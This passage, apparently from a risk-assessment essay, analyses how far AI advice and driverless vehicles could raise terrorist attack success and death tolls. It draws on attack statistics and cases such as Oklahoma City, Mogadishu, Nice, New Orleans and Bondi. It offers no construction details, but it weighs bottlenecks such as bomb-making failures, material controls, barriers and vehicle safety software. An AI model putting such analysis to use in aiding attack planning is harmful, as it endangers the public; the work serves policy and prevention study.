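| All terrorist attacks, EU, 2024 | 58 | 33% | 9% | 59% |
| All terrorist attacks, EU, 2025 | 45 | 44% | 7% | 49% |
| Bombs on public transport, advanced economies, 2004–21 | 120 | 44% | 17% | 38% |
| Bombs on public transport, other countries, 2004–21 | 2,394 | 20% | 4% | 76% |

*Outcomes from START, Europol, and Jenkins and Butterworth, whose transport study is discussed below. The sources define success differently, and the last two rows count bombs instead of plots.*

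Europol's totals combine different kinds of attack. Left-wing and anarchist groups completed 11 of their 12 attacks in 2025, mostly against buildings and vehicles, and hurt nobody. Jihadists and right-wing extremists, who more often attack people, completed 10 of their 29, and the authorities foiled all of the other 19. A completion rate of about a third is therefore a better guide to plots to kill people than the overall rate of a half.

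Foiled plots normally end in planning or acquisition, but neither START nor Europol reports how many end at each stage. An arrest during preparation doesn't prove that the plotter found preparation difficult. Someone who already has a gun and a target may be arrested because a friend called the police. Better information about weapons or targets would not have prevented that arrest, although a plotter who needed fewer accomplices might have had fewer people who could report them.

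### When a bomb fails

Bombs fail at the scene much more often than guns. *The Use of Explosive Devices in Attacks on Public Surface Transportation* (Jenkins and Butterworth, Mineta Transportation Institute, 2023) covers attacks on trains, buses, ferries and stations between 2004 and 2021. In economically advanced countries, 45 of 120 devices went off as planned. Another 53 were discovered, 20 malfunctioned or went off at the wrong time or place, and the outcome of two is unknown.

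Most of the discoveries probably came after the bomber had left the device at its target. Passengers, other members of the public and transport staff stopped 20 of the 28 attacks for which the study identifies who intervened, though a few of those attacks did not involve bombs. If most devices were found that late, most of these bombs failed at execution, and the claim that attackers already execute existing methods well is wrong for bombs on transport in rich countries. The claim is much closer to the truth elsewhere, where 76 per cent of devices went off as planned.

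But an attack may fail at a later stage than the one where the attackers made their mistake. A bomb that does not explode fails at execution, though the cause is usually a mistake in building it, which is part of acquisition.

| How the plot ends | Stage at which it ends | Stage where the cause lies |
|---|---|---|
| An acquaintance reports the plotters while they are choosing a target | Planning | Planning |
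| A seller reports a purchase and the police make an arrest | Acquisition | Acquisition |
| The bomb reaches its target but does not explode | Execution | Acquisition |
| A passenger finds the bomb in time | Execution | Execution |
| The attacker panics or goes to the wrong place | Execution | Execution, or poor planning |

Arguments about AI often fail to distinguish badly built bombs from badly executed attacks. Counting every dud as a failure of execution makes automating execution look more useful to attackers than it is, because software that steers a vehicle or drone can't repair a badly made bomb. The London car bombs of 2007 failed even though they were already where the attackers wanted them, though advice on building them might have made a difference.

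The transport data give a rough upper limit for this effect. If all 20 devices that went wrong in advanced economies had worked, 65 would have gone off as planned instead of 45, an increase of 44 per cent. In other countries the increase would have been about 5 per cent. Both figures assume that the advice was perfect and that the mistakes were made in building the bombs, not in placing them.

Automatic delivery could reduce the number of bombs that people find before they explode, since a weapon that explodes on arrival gives nobody time to notice it. Suicide bombers, who already have this advantage, carried 11 of the 120 devices and caused 72 of the 265 deaths.

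These limits on how many bombs work don't translate directly into fewer deaths. Jenkins and Butterworth attribute 131 of the deaths in advanced economies to devices that did not go off as planned, including 44 to six that never detonated, apparently because they divide the deaths in each attack equally among its bombs. In the Madrid attack, ten of the 13 devices exploded and 191 people died. An equal share is 14.7 deaths per device, so the three duds would account for 44. Other devices counted as failures exploded early or away from the target, and such bombs can still kill many people.

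### Controls on explosive materials

Jenkins and Butterworth offer one explanation for the low success rate in advanced economies. In the 1970s, American bombers could easily get commercial explosives, which took little skill to use. Governments have since tightened controls on explosives and the chemicals used to make them, and sellers watch for unusual purchases. A would-be bomber now often has to make the explosive, which is harder. Most attackers in these countries also act alone and only once, so they can't learn from a failure. Jenkins and Butterworth caution that the decline in successful bombings may also reflect better prevention, or attackers who can't or don't want to kill large numbers of people.

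Such controls act on goods and people, so they still work when information is freely available, even from a chatbot that explains chemistry well. A person may know exactly what to buy and still find nobody willing to sell it. Buying materials usually involves someone who might notice, and a report from a suspicious seller gives the police a person to investigate, however good that person's plan is. Oftedal found that the European cells' finances looked like anyone else's except when the cells bought weapons or bomb ingredients.

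However, strict controls on explosives make good advice, including advice from AI, more useful to bombers. When finished explosives are hard to get, bombers have to make their own, which takes more knowledge than buying them. The advice would still have to make up for a lack of practice. The bomber would also still have to get the materials, but controls on these have gaps. Europol reports that people preparing attacks in 2025 continued to rely on online manuals and on ingredients that the public can buy.

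The controls also do not restrict knives, cars or, in much of the United States, guns. START notes that owning a gun or a vehicle is nearly always legal and may not make the police suspicious, so prevention depends heavily on bystanders reporting what they see or hear.

Attackers seem to have responded by choosing other weapons. They used only explosives in 16 per cent of attacks on public transport in advanced economies, against 56 per cent elsewhere. In the EU, lone attackers completed 12 attacks in 2025, nine of them with blades and none with a bomb. A person whom AI helps to build a bomb might otherwise have used a knife or a car, so the uplift could be large if the bomb works and negative if it doesn't.

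### Plots that leave no record

All these figures omit people who considered an attack and gave up before anyone noticed. START includes a foiled plot only if the plotter had identified a possible target and taken at least one step towards the attack, such as getting a weapon, watching the target, raising money or writing a manifesto. Oftedal's sample is narrower still, covering only the 49 of 123 plots in Western Europe over twenty years for which there was enough information about money.

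Plots abandoned without being detected are missing from the data, which makes preparation look easier than it is. In START's firearms data, 338 of 745 plotters (45 per cent) got as far as trying to use a gun. If for each of the 745 another person had seriously considered an attack and dropped the idea unnoticed, the success rate for preparation would fall to 23 per cent, while the rate for execution would stay at 93 per cent. The sceptics' first premise would then look stronger, but perfect help with preparation could multiply the number of attacks by 4.4 instead of 2.2.

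How much of that increase AI could cause depends on why people give up. Someone who couldn't work out how to proceed might continue with a chatbot's help, but someone who lost the desire to kill, or feared arrest, probably would not. Criminal records can't show how many people are in each group.

There is also an opposite bias, because some arrested plotters would never have attacked. A person who named a target and wrote a manifesto meets START's criteria, even if he would have lost interest a week later. Counting him as a foiled attacker exaggerates how many attacks the police prevented and how many more would occur if AI helped plotters avoid arrest.

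## Truck bombs and the problem of the driver

The Oklahoma City bombing of 19 April 1995 shows more about what it takes to complete a large attack than foiled plots do, because nobody stopped it and prosecutors later reconstructed the preparations month by month. Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols, friends from the army, bombed a federal office building with a rented truck and killed 168 people. They prepared for seven months and McVeigh delivered the bomb in a few minutes, which matches the division of effort in the sceptical argument.

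### Oklahoma City

CBS News' *The Crime* gives the chronology from court documents. McVeigh and Nichols began buying and stealing materials in September 1994. In December McVeigh went to look at the building with Michael Fortier, another army friend. In January he and Nichols sold guns they had stolen from a dealer and used the money for the last stages of the plot. They rented the truck and built the bomb in the final week. Very few people had to keep the secret. According to the FBI's *Oklahoma City Bombing*, Nichols helped build the bomb and Fortier knew of the plan.

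Delivering the bomb was easy. According to the FBI, McVeigh parked outside the building, locked the truck and headed for another car. Anyone able to drive a rental truck could have done this, so automation could not have raised the death toll by making delivery more reliable. It probably wouldn't have kept McVeigh out of prison either. Police arrested him within 90 minutes over a missing licence plate and a gun, but agents were already tracing the truck through its rental, a trail he had left when he acquired it.

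The death toll depended mostly on the building. Of the 361 people inside, 163 died, along with five other people, one of them a volunteer rescuer. The blast destroyed about a third of the structure, and the upper floors fell onto one another. To kill more people, McVeigh and Nichols would have needed a more powerful bomb or a different target, which would have depended on what they could acquire and how they planned.

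Luck may have mattered too. Testimony at McVeigh's trial indicates that he believed officials in that building had decided on the final assault at Waco, Texas, where a federal siege of a religious sect ended in a deadly fire in 1993. That explains his choice of target even if he never considered how well the building would withstand a bomb. By contrast, the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 left a van in the garage under one tower, hoping to topple that tower onto the other and kill tens of thousands. The tower stood, and six people died.

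### Mogadishu

The truck bomb that exploded in Mogadishu, Somalia, on 14 October 2017 killed about three and a half times as many people as McVeigh's in Oklahoma City. The government had counted 358 dead by 20 October. A committee then spoke to relatives of people who might have been nearby and raised the figure to 512, as Africanews (2017) reported. Its final count was 587, according to Hiiraan Online's *Committee* (2018).

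Nobody claimed the attack, but the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, judged that the Islamist group al-Shabaab was "almost certainly" behind it. It is unclear how long the attack took to prepare. Investigators suspected it was revenge for a raid on the bomber's home town that August, which would have left about two months. But al-Shabaab had been sending out suicide bombers since 2006, so it already had most of what it needed, including people willing to drive.

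Officials believe the attackers meant the truck for the guarded airport compound that housed the United Nations, most embassies and African Union troops. It never got there. Security officers stopped it in traffic and were about to search it when the driver broke away and the bomb exploded at a crowded junction, beside a fuel tanker that made the fire much worse. (In another account, the driver parked on a busy street and set off the bomb.)

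The attackers failed to carry out their plan, yet 587 people died. The simple formula for expected deaths assumes that a failed execution kills nobody, so it is badly wrong here. The death toll depended on where the truck happened to be when it exploded. With automatic guidance, the truck might have reached the compound, where fewer people might have been within reach of the blast, or guards might have stopped it at the gate. It's hard to see how better guidance would have raised the death toll.

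More accurate delivery would not necessarily cause more deaths. Warner and Chapin (2018) concluded in *Targeted Terror* that al-Shabaab mostly uses suicide attacks against particular enemies, such as Somali officials and foreign personnel, and tries to avoid unnecessary civilian deaths. A group with those aims might use better guidance to kill its targets while killing fewer bystanders.

| Vehicle bombing | People killed | How the attackers delivered the bomb |
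|---|---|---|
| Iraqi embassy, Beirut, 1981 | 61 | Suicide driver |
| World Trade Center, New York, 1993 | 6 | Van left in a garage |
| Federal building, Oklahoma City, 1995 | 168 | Truck left outside |
| US embassies, Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, 1998 | 224 in two bombings | Suicide drivers |
| Market area, Mogadishu, February 2017 | 39 | Suicide driver |
| Junction, Mogadishu, 14 October 2017 | 587 | Driver, short of the probable target |
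| Hotel, Mogadishu, 28 October 2017 | 25, including deaths in related attacks that day | Suicide driver |

*Selected vehicle bombings. These are well-known cases, so they say nothing about the average.*

### Getting the vehicle to the target

Finally, somebody must deliver the vehicle and accept a risk of arrest or death. *A Smart Bomb in Every Garage?*, a 2015 START essay by Jeffrey Lewis, who has written a history of suicide bombing, traces how groups have dealt with this problem. The Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, took up car bombs in the 1970s partly because fewer volunteers were needed to plant them. But someone still had to stop the car and get away, which complicated the plan, and nobody could redirect the bomb afterwards.

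On 15 December 1981 a driver took a car bomb into the Iraqi embassy compound in Beirut and set it off from inside the car. It was the first known suicide bombing in the Middle East. Lewis thinks of such a driver as a guidance system, a human substitute for the electronics in rich states' missiles. A suicide attack also needs no escape plan. The Atlantic's *The Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003) called suicide bombings "less complicated and compromising" than other terrorist operations.

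Lewis (2016), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, attributes the high death tolls of suicide bombings to the bomber's ability to choose the place and moment during the attack. The Oklahoma City bombing killed many people without this ability, because the target was a building that couldn't move and McVeigh could park next to it. Berman and Laitin, in *Hard Targets*, argue that suicide attacks are most useful where the state is strong and protects its targets well. A driver who is prepared to die therefore matters most when a group can't leave a vehicle where it wants.

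Some groups have used force instead of persuasion. In 1990 the Provisional IRA threatened captives' families to make the captives drive bombs to army checkpoints in Northern Ireland. The bombs killed six soldiers and one of the drivers. Boko Haram, an Islamist group based in Nigeria, has forced abducted young women to carry out suicide attacks, though not generally as drivers. A group that uses coercion doesn't need a volunteer, but it does need other people to capture and control the victim.

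The Islamic State tried to make car bombs that didn't need anyone inside. The Express Tribune's *Islamic State working on driverless car bombs* (2016) describes footage, obtained by Sky News, of working remote-controlled cars at a site in Syria where the group also trained people for attacks in Europe. The headline is misleading because a person still drives a remote-controlled car from a distance. Remote control can save the driver's life, but the group still needs one operator for each moving vehicle.

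### How scarce are willing drivers?

The Islamic State's own claims suggest that it was not short of volunteers, although the Italian defence site Difesa Online took the remote-controlled cars as a sign that they were running out. SOFREP, a military news site, reports that the group claimed 815 suicide car bombs in a single year, more than two a day. The group may have inflated that number for propaganda, but Lewis, in an essay for START, reports at least 57 car bombs in the first three weeks of May 2015, during the campaign for the Iraqi city of Ramadi, and says that suicide bombers drove most of them.

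The Islamic State could use so many because an organisation supported the drivers. According to Musings on Iraq (2019), its conquests let it build car bombs on an industrial scale, whereas earlier bombers had relied on small garages and workshops. It may still have wanted remote-controlled cars to use in Europe, where it had no territory and far fewer people, or to keep experienced fighters alive.

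Al-Shabaab looks more like a group with a limited supply of volunteers. Warner and Chapin counted 155 attacks by at least 216 suicide bombers between September 2006 and October 2017, with zero to four attacks each month. Vehicles carried about 60 per cent of the devices that bombers set off themselves. But al-Shabaab sent almost half of its bombers out in teams, which would be odd if volunteers were scarce. A shortage of suitable targets or vehicles, or a decision to save the method for important targets, would explain the low rate about as well.

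(The attacks also show how uncertain lethality can be even for a well-studied group. Warner and Chapin give a total of between 595 and 2,218 deaths and an average of 14.3 per operation. That average uses the top of the range. The bottom gives 3.8.)

Willing drivers are probably scarcest for small cells and people acting alone. Lewis writes that one of the hardest parts of a suicide-bombing campaign is training young people to kill themselves when and where the group chooses, and worries that less lethal groups in Europe and the United States could get the benefits of a suicide bomber without that work. But small cells and lone attackers usually lack bombs too. Lone attackers in the European Union completed no bombings in 2025, while the Islamic State at its height had large numbers of both bombs and drivers.

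For each vehicle bombing, a group needs a working bomb and a way to deliver it. Self-driving cars could raise the number of attacks from four to ten for a group with ten bombs and four drivers, but would add nothing if it had four bombs and ten drivers. The danger is greatest from a group that can build powerful bombs repeatedly but can't find people to deliver them. The Provisional IRA may be the best historical example, since it built many car bombs and did not make a practice of suicide attacks.

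### What a self-driving car would change

The best documented plan for a driverless car bomb belonged to Farhad Salah, an Islamic State supporter arrested in the north of England in December 2017. He wanted to put explosives in a driverless vehicle so that he would survive the attack. A week before his arrest he wrote that "everything is perfect only the programme is left". Prosecutors said he was in the early stages of testing small devices, so he lacked a suitable bomb as well as the software. Police never identified a target. A judge jailed him for 15 years, and a senior detective called the driverless part of the plan "aspirational", according to The Independent's *Man who plotted terrorist attack using explosive driverless car jailed*.

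Salah's case gives some support to the view that automation will tempt people who don't want to die, but it can't show that he wouldn't have planned an attack without automation. Prosecutors said he was increasingly desperate to do something for the Islamic State, and he could have planned to leave a bomb somewhere and walk away.

The evidence about organised groups is thinner. The Finnish security company F-Secure reported "concrete evidence" that the Islamic State was considering self-driving cars for both bombing and ramming (Black 2018, *Autonomous Vehicles*). Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote in Breaking Defense in September 2026 that Islamic State operatives had consulted AI about designing remote-controlled vehicles to carry bombs. His article, *Overlooking the obvious*, mentions no resulting attack. Broekaert and Clarke found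 that no terrorist had yet delivered explosives in a self-driving car.

The rest of the evidence is prediction. Government Technology's *Forget the Suicide Bomber* describes a hypothetical terrorist who is "willing to do anything, except die", and cites an FBI warning that driverless cars could be used as bombs. *Self-driving cars create new opportunities for terrorist attacks* (Kasperowicz, 2023) reports that Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, was still in 2023 describing autonomous vehicles as a possible tool for causing physical harm. These warnings identify a real possibility, but repeating them for years hasn't strengthened the evidence.

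Driverless cars have become much more available, though availability varies a lot by place. Waymo's robotaxis were open to the public in 14 cities in 2026, according to a headline on NewsNow's *Self-Driving Cars News*. In London, a couple of dozen driverless cars were on trial in October 2026, with safety drivers in control. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, describes overtaking one that had stopped in a one-way street because it could not determine whether a car being parked was in its way.

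Makers design self-driving cars to avoid collisions, which may be a serious drawback for an attacker who wants to reach a guarded building. Lewis's essay for START urges makers to build in safeguards against deliberate misuse too. A suicide driver, by contrast, can ignore traffic rules, react to guards and change targets. So a self-driving car might be a poor substitute, at least at first, and deaths per attack could fall as more people attempted attacks.

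A self-driving car has clearer advantages over a parked one, because nobody needs to approach the target and the bomb doesn't have to sit there where someone might find it. But in the Oklahoma City bombing, it would only have replaced McVeigh's short drive and walk, and the same bomb in the same place would have exploded with the same force. A self-driving car can make an attack deadlier only by reaching a place, or arriving at a time, that the attacker couldn't have managed before. It would probably have a larger effect on how many people attempt attacks.

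### Oklahoma City and Boston

Brobst argues mainly that AI can help attackers before the drive, with "knowledge, planning, and logistics". In the Breaking Defense article, Brobst says these largely explain the difference between Oklahoma City and the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five people by Brobst's count. (The bombs killed three people, and two police officers died as a result of the pursuit of the bombers.)

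This directly challenges the sceptics' unstated assumption that AI would not change how many people a successful attack kills. If advice could make an attack like the Boston Marathon bombing as deadly as the Oklahoma City bombing, deaths would rise more than thirtyfold without any improvement in delivery. Brobst adds that incompetence and poor logistics cause many attacks to fail, so better information could also raise the number that succeed.

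The comparison is weakest on access to information. According to Brobst, McVeigh and Nichols learned from military training, printed manuals and a novel. The Boston bombers used instructions from an al-Qaeda magazine. Brobst concludes that "superior access to information" made the Oklahoma City bombing deadlier, yet anyone with an internet connection in 2013 could find far more information than two men with books could in 1994. Perhaps the Oklahoma City bombers had better instructions, or their army training gave them practical skill. A chatbot could improve on bad instructions more easily than it could replace training.

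Materials explain much of the gap. The Boston bombs were much smaller, and someone who knows how to make a larger bomb still has to get the materials. McVeigh and Nichols spent seven months buying and stealing theirs, when controls on explosive materials were looser than they are now. Other people had many chances to notice something in that time, and a plotter who copied them today would risk being noticed at every purchase.

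The targets also differed. In Oklahoma City 97 per cent of the dead had been inside a building that partly collapsed, while the Boston bombs went off in an open street. The Oklahoma City explosion was far more powerful, but it killed only four people outside the federal building, one more than the Boston bombs killed. This shows how much of the toll came from the building, though it isn't a fair measure of what the larger bomb would have done to a marathon crowd. Brobst could reply that choosing a target is part of planning, and AI might help an attacker choose a deadlier one. But McVeigh seems to have chosen his because of a grievance about Waco.

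Mogadishu offers a better-controlled comparison than Boston. Three vehicle bombings there in 2017, all probably by al-Shabaab, killed 39, 587 and 25 people, and the last two were only two weeks apart in October. The group's knowledge can hardly have changed that much in so short a time. Location, a nearby fuel tanker and an interrupted journey can make death tolls differ more than twentyfold. Oklahoma City is also an extreme case to use as a standard. Under the power law that Clauset and colleagues fitted, only about one in 50 of the attacks that kill ten or more people kills at least 168, the toll in Oklahoma City.

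But Brobst's worry doesn't depend on AI making such attacks likely. Oklahoma City killed 168 people, about 34 times the five killed in Boston, so a plan on the scale of Oklahoma City could be 30 times less likely to succeed than one on the scale of Boston and still kill more people on average. Total deaths could therefore rise if AI persuaded some plotters to attempt something larger, even if nearly all of them failed.

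The failed London car bombs of 2007 are stronger evidence than the Boston bombing that knowledge matters, because the London attackers had everything they needed except a working bomb.

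## Vehicle and gun attacks on crowds at public events

Someone who drives into a crowd or shoots at one does not need a working bomb, which the London attackers of 2007 lacked. On 14 July 2016 a man drove a truck through a crowd at the Bastille Day fireworks in Nice, France, and killed 86 people. On 1 January 2025 a man in a pickup truck killed 14 people on Bourbon Street in New Orleans. Two gunmen killed 15 at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025. An organised team carried out the deadliest of these attacks. On 22 March 2024 four Islamic State gunmen shot concertgoers at Crocus City Hall, outside Moscow, and set the building on fire, killing more than 140 people.

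### Months of preparation, little of it difficult

Sceptics argue that planning and acquisition are the hard part of an attack. In Nice, New Orleans and Sydney, these steps took time but required little skill or money. The driver in Nice rented his truck only days before the attack, although the Paris prosecutor said soon afterwards that the driver seemed to have been considering it for months.

Shamsud-Din Jabbar, the army veteran who attacked New Orleans, had visited the city twice before and filmed the French Quarter with Meta's smart glasses, according to Fortune's *New Orleans attacker used Meta smart glasses to record street months before* (2025). He made one of the recordings while cycling on 31 October, two months before the attack. A phone could have recorded the same streets. He wore the glasses during the attack but did not turn them on, ABC News reports in *What to know about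 the Meta glasses the New Orleans attacker used*.

The rest of his research was just as ordinary. CBS News' *FBI reveals New Orleans attacker's online search history, releases new image* describes web searches about past shootings in the city, how to get onto a Bourbon Street balcony and, hours before the attack, a recent ramming at a German Christmas market. Broekaert and Clarke write that he rented an electric truck through a service that lets private owners rent out their vehicles. A chatbot might have saved him a few hours of searching in a plot that lasted at least two months.

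The Bondi gunmen were a father and son, and The Independent reports that police believe they planned "meticulously" for several months and visited the beach two days before the attack. *Bondi shooters threw unexploded pipe bombs at crowd* (Hairsine, 2025) reports that the father legally owned six rifles and shotguns, and police say the two practised shooting in the countryside. The guns were the hardest thing to acquire, and a chatbot could not have supplied them. Police shot the father dead at the scene. Much of this account comes from police filings in the case against the son, who faced 59 charges, rather than from a verdict.

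The Crocus City Hall attack took more organisation than the one in New Orleans. Somebody had to bring four gunmen together, arm them and get them to the hall, and Russian prosecutors charged more than a dozen alleged accomplices. A plot of that size involves messages, money and travel, so AI would have more to help with. Broekaert and Clarke describe a use of AI after the attack, when an Islamic State supporter circulated an AI-generated news bulletin about it.

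Small plots also give police less to find. Mike Burgess, who heads Australia's domestic intelligence agency, told the royal commission into the Bondi attack that such plots are extremely hard to detect when attackers don't discuss them with a wider circle (SBS, *Authorities had no reason to suspect Bondi shooting, royal comission hears*). The Institute for Economics & Peace (2026) reports that people acting alone carried out 93 per cent of fatal terrorist attacks in the West over the past five years, and that they are three times as likely as groups to succeed. They may succeed more often partly because they choose simpler attacks.

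These cases don't fit the sceptics' first premise very well, since preparation was not much of an obstacle for someone who could rent a truck or already owned a gun. But they support the sceptics' conclusion, because AI can do little to make such simple preparation easier.

### The bombs that failed

The attackers in New Orleans and Sydney also brought bombs, but none of those they placed or threw went off. Jabbar left two in the French Quarter. Good Morning America quotes a federal official as saying that police may have killed him before he could detonate them, or that he may have used the wrong mechanism. At Bondi, police say, the gunmen threw four devices into the crowd before they started shooting. A preliminary analysis found the devices "viable", but all four failed. The truck and the guns caused all 29 deaths in the two attacks.

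This is good evidence that simple methods work, but it also shows where better advice might have made both attacks deadlier. Jabbar and the Bondi gunmen tried to use bombs as well as simpler methods, so any bomb that worked would have added to the toll.

It is hard to say how much higher the death toll would have been. If the six devices had exploded, they would have killed six or seven people at the long-run average for bombings without a suicide bomber, and probably more in a packed street. But if Jabbar's bombs failed only because he was already dead, advice on building them would have changed nothing.

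### How crowded the place is

Brian Michael Jenkins and Bruce Butterworth keep a database of vehicle rammings at the Mineta Transportation Institute, including attacks with no political motive. Their *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (2025) counts 156 attacks in economically advanced countries since 2013, with 251 deaths, or 1.6 per attack. The attack in Nice accounts for more than a third of those deaths. Without it, the average is 1.1, and France's total falls from 88 deaths in 12 attacks to two deaths in 11.

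The number of deaths depends heavily on where the attack happens. The 46 attacks on public gatherings and pedestrianised streets killed 193 people, an average of 4.2 per attack. The other 110, mostly on ordinary streets or outside public buildings, killed 58, an average of about 0.5. The average in crowded places was therefore roughly eight times as high, and still more than four times as high without the Nice attack. The weapon was much the same, and driving takes no more skill in one place than in the other. Jenkins and Butterworth add that tolls are far higher where people can't easily escape or protect themselves, and where the vehicle is large and fast.

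The same holds for gun attacks. In September 2025 a man drove a pickup into a church in Michigan and reportedly opened fire and started a blaze, according to the Mineta Transportation Institute's *Rising Vehicle Ramming Threats Pose Ongoing Continuing Risk, New Report Warns*. At least four people died. The gunmen at Crocus City Hall also combined shooting with fire and killed about 35 times as many people, but there were four of them and they attacked a concert audience.

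An attacker can find a crowd in a public calendar of events. The attackers in Nice, New Orleans and Sydney all chose well-advertised events, with no known help from AI. AI might still point a careless attacker to a deadlier target than he would have chosen himself.

### Barriers

Bourbon Street normally had bollards, short posts that keep vehicles out, but on New Year's Day they were gone because the city was replacing them before the Super Bowl in February. Jabbar drove onto the pavement and round a police car that was serving as a temporary barricade. Local 10's *The French Quarter's metal barriers were gone on New Year's* (2025) quotes Rob Reiter, an expert on protecting crowds from vehicles, who thought temporary or permanent barriers could have prevented or limited the attack.

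City officials partly disagreed, saying the bollards alone would not have kept Jabbar off the pavement, CBS News reports. The two positions are compatible, because the city had also used movable steel barriers in the past. The delay is harder to defend, because work on the bollards began in November 2024, five years after a report had recommended fixing them immediately.

The truck travelled nearly three blocks before it hit a parked construction vehicle, according to Michigan Public's *FBI says the suspect in the deadly New Orleans truck attack acted* (2025). The construction vehicle, which happened to be there, stopped the truck two or three blocks past the point where a barrier was missing. Jabbar exchanged fire with the police only after the crash, according to *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan*, the review by Louisiana's emergency agency, GOHSEP.

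The Mineta researchers counted 27 rammings worldwide, with 76 deaths, between November 2024 and July 2025, which they call a surge. (The study's abstract gives the period as seven months, but it is nine.) Yet the institute says deaths per attack have risen only slightly in recent years. In CIR Magazine's *Vehicle rammings on the rise*, Jenkins says this probably reflects better protection at public events, including barriers, and the absence of another attack like Nice.

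Of the explanations offered, only better protection is a possible cause, and the study doesn't test how much it has contributed. The absence of another attack like the one in Nice restates the fact that needs explaining, and it could easily be luck because the distribution is heavy-tailed. The study's charts also show total deaths rather than deaths per attack, and the upward trend in advanced economies appears only because the study excludes the 98 people killed in Nice and Berlin in 2016. Including them would make the trend slope down.

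The death toll from the nine-month surge depends just as much on single events. Slightly more than half of the 76 deaths came from one attack in Guangdong, China, by a man angry about his divorce settlement. The 27 attacks killed an average of 2.8 people each, or about 1.4 without Guangdong. Only eight of the attacks had an ideological motive. I wouldn't conclude from these numbers that terrorism is becoming more or less deadly.

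### How fast the police respond

The police response limited the death toll at Bondi less than one might expect. Lewin, in *Bondi Beach terror attack probed as ASIO and NSW Police face scrutiny*, reports that counsel for the royal commission said the gunmen shot 11 people, ten of them fatally, in the first 29 seconds. The attack lasted nearly eight minutes, until police shot both men. If police had stopped the gunmen after half a minute, they might have saved five of the 15 people killed.

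A knife attack at a shopping centre in nearby Bondi Junction in April 2024 followed a similar course. The attacker was psychotic and had no terrorist aim. The NSW Coroners Court's *Findings* (2026) record that he stabbed 16 people, six of them fatally, in just under three minutes. A police inspector shot him about six minutes after the attack began.

Police can do more to stop an attack if they are already at the event. New South Wales Police had given the Hanukkah event the lowest of their three risk ratings, and only four officers and an area commander attended, at various times. The officers who responded had pistols, while the attackers had long guns. The Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion's *Interim Report* (April 2026) recommended that police extend the procedures they use for the Jewish High Holy Days to other high-risk Jewish events. It also called for a national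 gun buyback to limit access to guns.

Response time mattered more at Crocus City Hall. The gunmen drove away before the police could stop them, and people kept dying in the burning building after they left. In Nice, the police shot the driver, ending the attack, but he had already driven more than a kilometre along the seafront.

### What automation could add

Neither truck driver had trouble reaching the crowd, so automation could not have made their attacks deadlier by delivering the vehicle more reliably. At Bondi and Crocus City Hall there was no driving to automate in the attack itself. (Armed drones are a different matter, because they can fly over a barrier.)

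The Nice attack suggests one way a driverless truck might kill more people, because police couldn't stop it by shooting the driver. How much difference this would make depends on what else might stop the truck. A barrier works equally well with or without a driver, and an obstacle stopped the vehicle in the New Orleans attack.

Automation might have a larger effect on how many people attempt an attack. Jenkins and Butterworth suggest that rammings, which are so easy to carry out, aren't more common because they are dangerous for the attacker. In 324 rammings worldwide, 96 of the 350 attackers died, about 27 per cent. Jenkins and Butterworth compare this with aircraft hijacking, which rose sharply in the late 1960s, when hijackers ran little risk. None of the 225 hijackers of 1968 and 1969 died. In 1972 about 18 per cent did, and hijackings then fell steeply.

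If fear of death limits the number of vehicle rammings, driverless vehicles could lead to more of them. The comparison with hijackings is suggestive at best, because American airports began screening every passenger in January 1973, and screening may explain the fall in hijackings better than hijackers' deaths do. An attacker who survived by using a driverless vehicle would usually still face a long prison sentence, particularly if he had rented the vehicle in his own name.

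Many of the people who ram crowds don't seem to weigh risks. In advanced economies since 1964, people with unknown motives or possible mental disturbance carried out 77 per cent of rammings and caused 37 per cent of the deaths. In July 2025 a driver who was reportedly angry at having to leave another venue injured at least 37 people outside a Los Angeles nightclub. Someone in that state is unlikely to arrange for a driverless car. The minority of attackers with a cause and a plan might do so, and they have caused most of the deaths, though the Nice attack accounts for a large part of their total.

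### Cars that brake for people

Many modern vehicles brake automatically when their sensors detect an imminent collision, and there is some evidence that this can limit an attack. In December 2016 a man drove a stolen truck into a Christmas market in Berlin and killed 12 people. German news media reported soon afterwards that the truck's automatic brakes had stopped it after less than 100 metres. The truck in Nice went more than ten times as far and killed seven times as many people, but the crowds, speeds and streets were different too, so the brakes can't account for the whole difference.

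Carmakers designed collision-avoidance systems for drivers who are about to crash by mistake, and the systems generally leave the final decision to the driver. Jabbar's truck was a recent electric model, and whatever safety systems it had did not prevent 14 deaths. Collision avoidance therefore only occasionally stops or slows a ramming by a human driver, which is too unreliable for event security to depend on.

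For ramming attacks, commercial self-driving cars are at present worse weapons than an ordinary rented truck, unless the attacker's main concern is to stay alive. The software makes the final driving decisions, and it is designed to avoid hitting people. This matters less for a car bomb, which only has to reach its target. A self-driving system might have steered Jabbar's truck round the construction vehicle, but it should also have braked for the first pedestrian. An attacker would have to defeat the car's central safety function, whereas a human driver can just keep going.

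### Several vehicles at once

A more alarming but conjectural possibility is that one person could send many driverless vehicles into crowds at the same time. F-Secure's report that the Islamic State had considered self-driving cars for ramming is evidence of interest, but there is no well-documented case of a terrorist carrying out a driverless ramming.

The attacker could rent or buy the vehicles, or take over someone else's fleet. If he rented or bought them, he wouldn't need drivers, but he would still have to acquire every car and alter its software. Taking over a fleet would require a serious cyberattack, and the operator would have a chance to shut the fleet down. Automation would therefore remove the difficulty of finding willing drivers but leave the attacker needing vehicles and technical skill, which sceptics say have always been the real obstacles.

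Using more vehicles wouldn't guarantee a high toll either. If five vehicles each killed as many people as the average ramming in an advanced economy, they would kill eight in total, fewer than Jabbar killed with one. If all five reached crowded places and matched the average there, they would kill 21, about a quarter of the number killed by one truck in an unprotected crowd in Nice. Those averages come from human drivers, and a coordinated attack might kill more or fewer people.

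## Drones in the hands of insurgent groups

Driverless ramming attacks are still hypothetical, but insurgent groups have flown armed drones for years, with pilots who can stay far from the target. If cheap remote delivery makes attacks deadlier, there should be evidence of it in these groups' past attacks.

### The Islamic State in Iraq and Syria

The Islamic State first killed with a drone in October 2016, when an explosive hidden in one went off as two Kurdish soldiers examined it. Within a few months the group was dropping grenade-sized bombs from modified commercial drones. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, puts the peak in the spring of 2017, with between 60 and more than 100 attacks a month across Iraq and Syria. By September, reported sightings of the group's drones had fallen to seven that month.

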